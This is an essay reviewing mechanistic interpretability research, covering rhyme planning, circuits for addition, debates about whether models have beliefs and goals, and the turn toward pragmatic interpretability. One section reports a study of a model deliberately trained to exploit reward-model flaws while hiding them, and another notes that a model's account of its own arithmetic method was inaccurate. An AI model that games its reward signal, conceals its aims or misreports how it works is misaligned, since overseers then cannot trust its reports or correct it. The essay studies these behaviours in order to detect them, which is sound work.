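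So far this is a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues review related mathematical results, many of them for idealized cases such as infinitely wide networks, but they propose a toy model and a practical tool only as future work. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics. The magnets have an obvious scale, distance along the chain, but nobody knows what the equivalent is in a language model. Dictionary size is a candidate because features split into narrower ones in larger SAEs, but Greenspan and colleagues expect the true scale to be more complicated than a single setting.

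In the workspace result, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance but largely controls what the model reports, so a ranking by variance might discard it early. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that low-variance directions are among the details one might safely discard, but they also warn that a measure of relevance may not match what a computation needs, and that some features shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behavior.

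### Populations instead of connections

A more radical proposal is to stop treating connections between parts as the main explanation. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer contrast two traditions in neuroscience. The first, named after Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by the signals that particular neurons send each other. The second, named after John Hopfield, explains it by the activity of whole populations of neurons, represented as a point moving through a space of possible states. The circuits program belongs largely to the first tradition.

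In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues compare a language model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and extract a direction that separates the two. They can then monitor the model's activations along this direction, or change them to influence its behavior, without first finding a circuit.

The population view suits some of the evidence well. We can describe the experiment with blended country names as a point that first follows the blend and then jumps to one end of a line. This description doesn't depend on which neurons or connections are responsible, and it could remain correct even when different searches produce different circuits. It may be all a researcher needs to predict or steer behavior.

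But a direction that tracks a concept can consist mostly of activity that doesn't matter for the behavior being studied. Gurnee and colleagues obtained their concept representations by a similar comparison, subtracting the average activations for 100 other concepts from the activations for one. About 93% of the variance in the result lay outside the J-space and had little effect on what the model reported. They had to test what the rest of the model does with each part to find this out. Clock and pizza networks also can't always be distinguished by their geometry.

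The workspace study uses both approaches. The researchers defined the J-space by directions, then searched the weights for attention heads that copy its contents between positions. To test these heads, they injected a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Ablating the top 1% of the heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The population description identifies what is available for report, and the heads help explain how it becomes available.

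### The prediction about motifs

In language models, motifs have not yet come to matter more than individual circuits, though *Zoom In* suggested they might. In the best candidate for a motif, one part of the model marks a position, and a later attention head uses the mark to find that position and copy something from it. Induction heads work this way. So does the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found, though they found it only in a model they had trained to have few connections. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) is about the related question of how far language models reuse and combine circuits.

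Olah attributes the shortage of known motifs to superposition. Features interfere least when they share neurons with unrelated features, so training would tend to scatter the members of a feature family across different neurons. This would hide patterns that are easy to see in vision models. The explanation is plausible, so the shortage is weak evidence about whether more motifs exist.

Researchers found branch specialization by browsing neurons, and the workspace by averaging effects on the output over many prompts. Neither required a catalogue of circuits, although Olah and colleagues expected to build upward from a foundation of well-understood ones. This is a bigger problem for the prediction, because it means motifs are not the only route to larger structures and may not be the best one.

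Motifs could still prove useful in the same way as network motifs in biology. Researchers would have to define a pattern precisely, including how it combines its signals, and show that it occurs more often in trained models than in suitably randomized ones. They could then look for it in an unanalyzed circuit, predict the effects of ablating each part, and test those predictions.

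## From circuits to behavior, beliefs and goals

A level of description between weights and behavior should let us work out what a network will do from what its circuits do. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behavior into statements about circuits, which are small enough to check.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using attribution graphs, they divided the task into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and they could change each one separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of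 "hot". A description with seven parts (two operations, two operands and three languages) therefore predicts 12 answers.

The researchers report these swaps one at a time, though, and the synonym features had to be several times more active than normal to change the answer. The features for opposites also seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, an important step that the graphs leave out because the method can't trace it.

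### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic had guessed that the model was writing word by word, without much forethought.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether these features affect the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that ended in "habit". This kind of change had an effect only at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one published example, injecting "rabbit"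 produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that these features represent the animal as well as the word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line to words that suited "habit". Before the suppression, the "rabbit" features had promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a". For this couplet, then, "the model planned to end with 'rabbit'" is a statement about the model's internals that passes the intervention test.

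The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned its rhymes, or the transcoder may have missed the features. The injections show that the model can write toward a word researchers give it, but they don't measure how often it chooses one by itself.

### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a stricter definition of planning. A model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it to output that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A model that is about to write "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". This is backward planning only if that representation causes the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model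 can predict "is" without knowing the city.

One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Turning such features off made "an" less likely. Where models had wrongly written "a", making the features five times more active greatly increased the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These changes had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", which is the more common article.

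One objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also prepare for the number in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is less plausible.

They found much less planning in couplets, where the models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward. When the researchers strengthened the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to that rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the new lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones did. When the researchers removed the last word and kept steering the model toward the new rhyme, the model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme from either line.

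*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of open models on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched in activations, one position at a time, from a prompt that calls for a different rhyme.

| Model | Highest rate of switching rhyme after a patch at the last word of line one | Same, after a patch at the line break |
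|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | High in early layers, then falls sharply around layer 30 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | Close to zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | Close to zero |

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route changed the rhyme 57% of the time. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. A repeat with steering vectors and far more prompts gave similar results overall. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, not whether the rest of the line prepared for it, so Gemma's state at the line break is evidence of forward planning but not yet of backward planning.

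*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models, so Claude is not the only model in which a later word can be influenced in advance. Models differ in where they store information about the later word and in how much it affects the words leading up to it.

The workspace study is probably the strongest case from 2026 because it links one internal state to many behaviors, while each of the rhyming studies explains only one kind of text. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But "France" is a topic, not a claim that could be true or false, so even this state is not a belief.

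### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it responded with the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Yet the attribution graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

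The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is the effect one would expect from the circuit's description in arithmetic problems, and it is the sort of upward connection that Olah and colleagues hoped for.

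Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition. Their result also doesn't show that the model does all arithmetic this way, or that its descriptions of its own methods are always wrong. To establish either, researchers would have to sample many kinds of problem instead of selecting ones where the method worked.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Planning and adding are things a model does. Whether it also understands or believes anything is a further question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own internal structure:

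- **Conceptual understanding** requires features that unify different appearances of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** requires connections between features that amount to facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- **Principled understanding** requires a circuit that replaces many memorized facts with a rule that connects them.

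Claude's method of addition is partly principled by this standard. Memorizing the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would take 10,000 entries, while a table for the last digits takes only 100. The model still relies on memorized facts, but it needs far fewer because it combines them with an estimate of the sum. Beckmann and Queloz would rather investigate how models understand than argue over whether they do. They also stress that models' understanding is very different from ours because models often run several mechanisms in parallel.

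Understanding a concept is different from believing something about it. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed *propositional interpretability*, a program to describe AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. One of its aims is "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. A list of active features contains too little information for such a record. Features for "dog", "man" and "bite" could all be active for both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The list also wouldn't show whether the model accepts either sentence, doubts it or is writing fiction.

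### Three views of beliefs and goals

Philosophers could draw three different conclusions from circuits about a model's beliefs and goals.

On the *inner-state view*, a belief or a goal is a state inside the system with the right causes and effects, so researchers can confirm that a system has one by finding that state. Fodor held a view of this type, and the "rabbit" features seem to fit it well. They are active before the line begins and influence the words leading to its ending, and replacing them changes how the line ends.

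On Dennett's *pattern view*, a system has a belief if ascribing that belief reliably predicts its behavior. A circuit can explain how the system produces the pattern, but it can't confirm or refute whether the system has the belief. Tacit representation supports this view, because a system could reliably act on a rule without any single part that represents it. Even when researchers find such a part, they have more to explain. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that learning that a network recognizes Arabic "with an Arabic feature" mostly postpones the question of how it recognizes Arabic.

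On the *corrective view*, circuits could show that we were wrong to ascribe a belief or goal to a system. For example, we might credit a system with a goal and then discover that a much simpler habit produces the same behavior.

To compare these views, imagine two programs that add every pair of two-digit numbers correctly. Adder A carries, as taught in school, while Adder B uses the two paths found in Claude. Suppose both are adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and we replace those digits with 1 and 2, but only in the part of each program that adds last digits.

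| | Adder A | Adder B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to 36 + 59 | 95 | 95 |
| Its description of its method | "I carried the 1" | "I carried the 1" |
| What the altered part passes on | Last digit 3, nothing to carry | Last digit 3 |
| Answer after the change | 83 | 93 |

Adder A now adds 3 and 5 in the tens column without a carry and gets 83. Adder B still estimates a sum near 92 and picks 93. If we say that either program believes 36 + 59 = 95, we should say it of both, because they use that answer in the same way and how they reached it seems irrelevant. The pattern view accounts for this belief well, and the inner-state view can also account for it if each program has a state that represents 95.

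The claim "I carried the 1" is different because it is about the method. It is true of Adder A and false of Adder B, which we can learn from their circuits but not from their sums. Dennett could accept this without giving up the pattern view, since how a program adds is a question about its design. Adder B's circuit doesn't rule out that Adder B believes the claim, because people also hold false beliefs about how they do things.

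The rhyming models are a real example of similar behavior with different circuits. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B can both complete couplets, and it seems reasonable to say that both aim to rhyme, wherever they store the rhyme information. But saying that a model chose its last word before starting the line is a claim about timing. That claim is well supported for Claude's rabbit couplet, but Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that it is false for most couplets by Qwen3 models. Circuits can provide more evidence for or against a description of a system when the description implies more about when or how the system does something.

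Circuits also matter to the pattern view as evidence. A pattern includes what a system would do in situations that nobody has tried, and two models that behave alike in every test so far may behave differently in a new one. Knowing their circuits could help us predict such differences. For Dennett, a circuit could give us a good reason to revise an ascription, though it wouldn't be what makes the ascription true.

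### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that another team had trained to have a hidden goal. The team gave it fictional research about flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit flaws described in the research that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

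The researchers found a feature for these flaws and tested it on 100 short texts. It was active on all 100 when they presented the texts as a user's messages to an assistant, but on only one without that format. Other features related to the flaws behaved similarly. These features also affected what the model wrote. After writing a poem, the model often added a second rhyme about the poem itself, a habit that training never directly rewarded. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%.

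The model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, but this was largely a habit rather than a result of the same goal. Training had directly rewarded adding chocolate to recipes, and most of the influence on this answer came from ordinary cooking features. The features for the flaws contributed only weakly, but they still mattered, because suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

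This case supports the corrective view better than the others do, because the circuits helped distinguish what a general goal explains from what a narrow habit explains. Behavioral tests could also have made this distinction, for example by checking whether the model stops recommending chocolate when it learns that reward models dislike it. The researchers already knew the hidden goal, which made the relevant features much easier to recognize. They warn that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that it is safe.

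### The case for working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should begin with large-scale patterns of activity, as representation engineering does, rather than with small components. Their reason is that neural networks are complex systems, with enormous numbers of weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists, who also study a complex system, don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

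They also argue from compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, we could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

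Their third argument is the field's record of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. These maps barely changed when researchers randomized some of the classifier's layers. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

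The analogy with weather is weaker than it looks, because the closest equivalent of molecules is single weights. Researchers describe a network by features and circuits to avoid tracking every weight, and meteorologists also rely on intermediate structures such as fronts and storms. The analogy does show that features and circuits are worth using only if they help researchers make predictions, as fronts help meteorologists.

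The compression argument counts against any short explanation of an entire model, but not against short explanations of particular behaviors or a long catalogue that researchers consult one entry at a time. The warning about unusual cases is still serious. Lindsey and colleagues say that a faithful description of a model apparently requires an overwhelmingly large causal graph, and the parts they leave out of their simplified diagrams could matter in rare situations.

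Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep much of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that individual components reveal little. Backup heads suggest another explanation, which is that models may keep their behavior because some of their parts are redundant. If so, researchers need to know more about the individual components.

Lindsey and colleagues had defended working from the bottom up a few weeks before this critique appeared. They argued that researchers working from the top down first need an idea of what to look for, and most people wouldn't guess the two-path method of addition. They expect guessing to become harder as models become more capable. They also say that when their method works, researchers can see the main mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, although confirming it takes longer. This partly answers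 the complaint about the months spent on Chinchilla, but it leaves out the work of training the transcoders and the majority of prompts, for which the method gave no satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler top-down methods are useful too, particularly for testing an existing hypothesis.

### The pragmatic turn

Some researchers at AI labs have also moved away from trying to explain whole models. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including a test in which SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, told podcast host Rob Wiblin that July that he no longer expected the field to reverse-engineer models completely.

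The team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only if these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this recommendation by citing Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

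*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this approach, arguing that a team that measures itself against simple baselines will keep whatever improves its score and drop work that produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. These warnings are fair, but they don't show that the search for circuits will produce a theory like theirs. Barez and colleagues treat "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as two of six research orientations, each with its own goals and trade-offs, and list as an open question how well proxies reflect the real problem.

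Most of this dispute is about how researchers should spend their time, not whether features and circuits are real. If a simple classifier detects harmful messages better than an SAE does, that is a good reason to use the classifier. But a detector only needs a signal that correlates with harmful intent, whether or not the model uses that signal in its own computation. The SAE's worse performance is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has separate features or which circuits connect them. A level of description could also be real but too much work to study, and a direction could be useful for steering even though most of it has no effect on the behavior in question.

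However, usefulness and reality are related. On Dennett's account, a real pattern has to help someone predict something, so a vocabulary that never improved on simpler descriptions would start to look like a mere way of talking. The comparison should use predictions that depend on how a model works, such as which year it will give after researchers swap one lookup feature for another. Researchers have used circuits to make some successful predictions of this kind, in cases they selected. We don't yet know how often such predictions would beat a simple baseline on randomly chosen cases.
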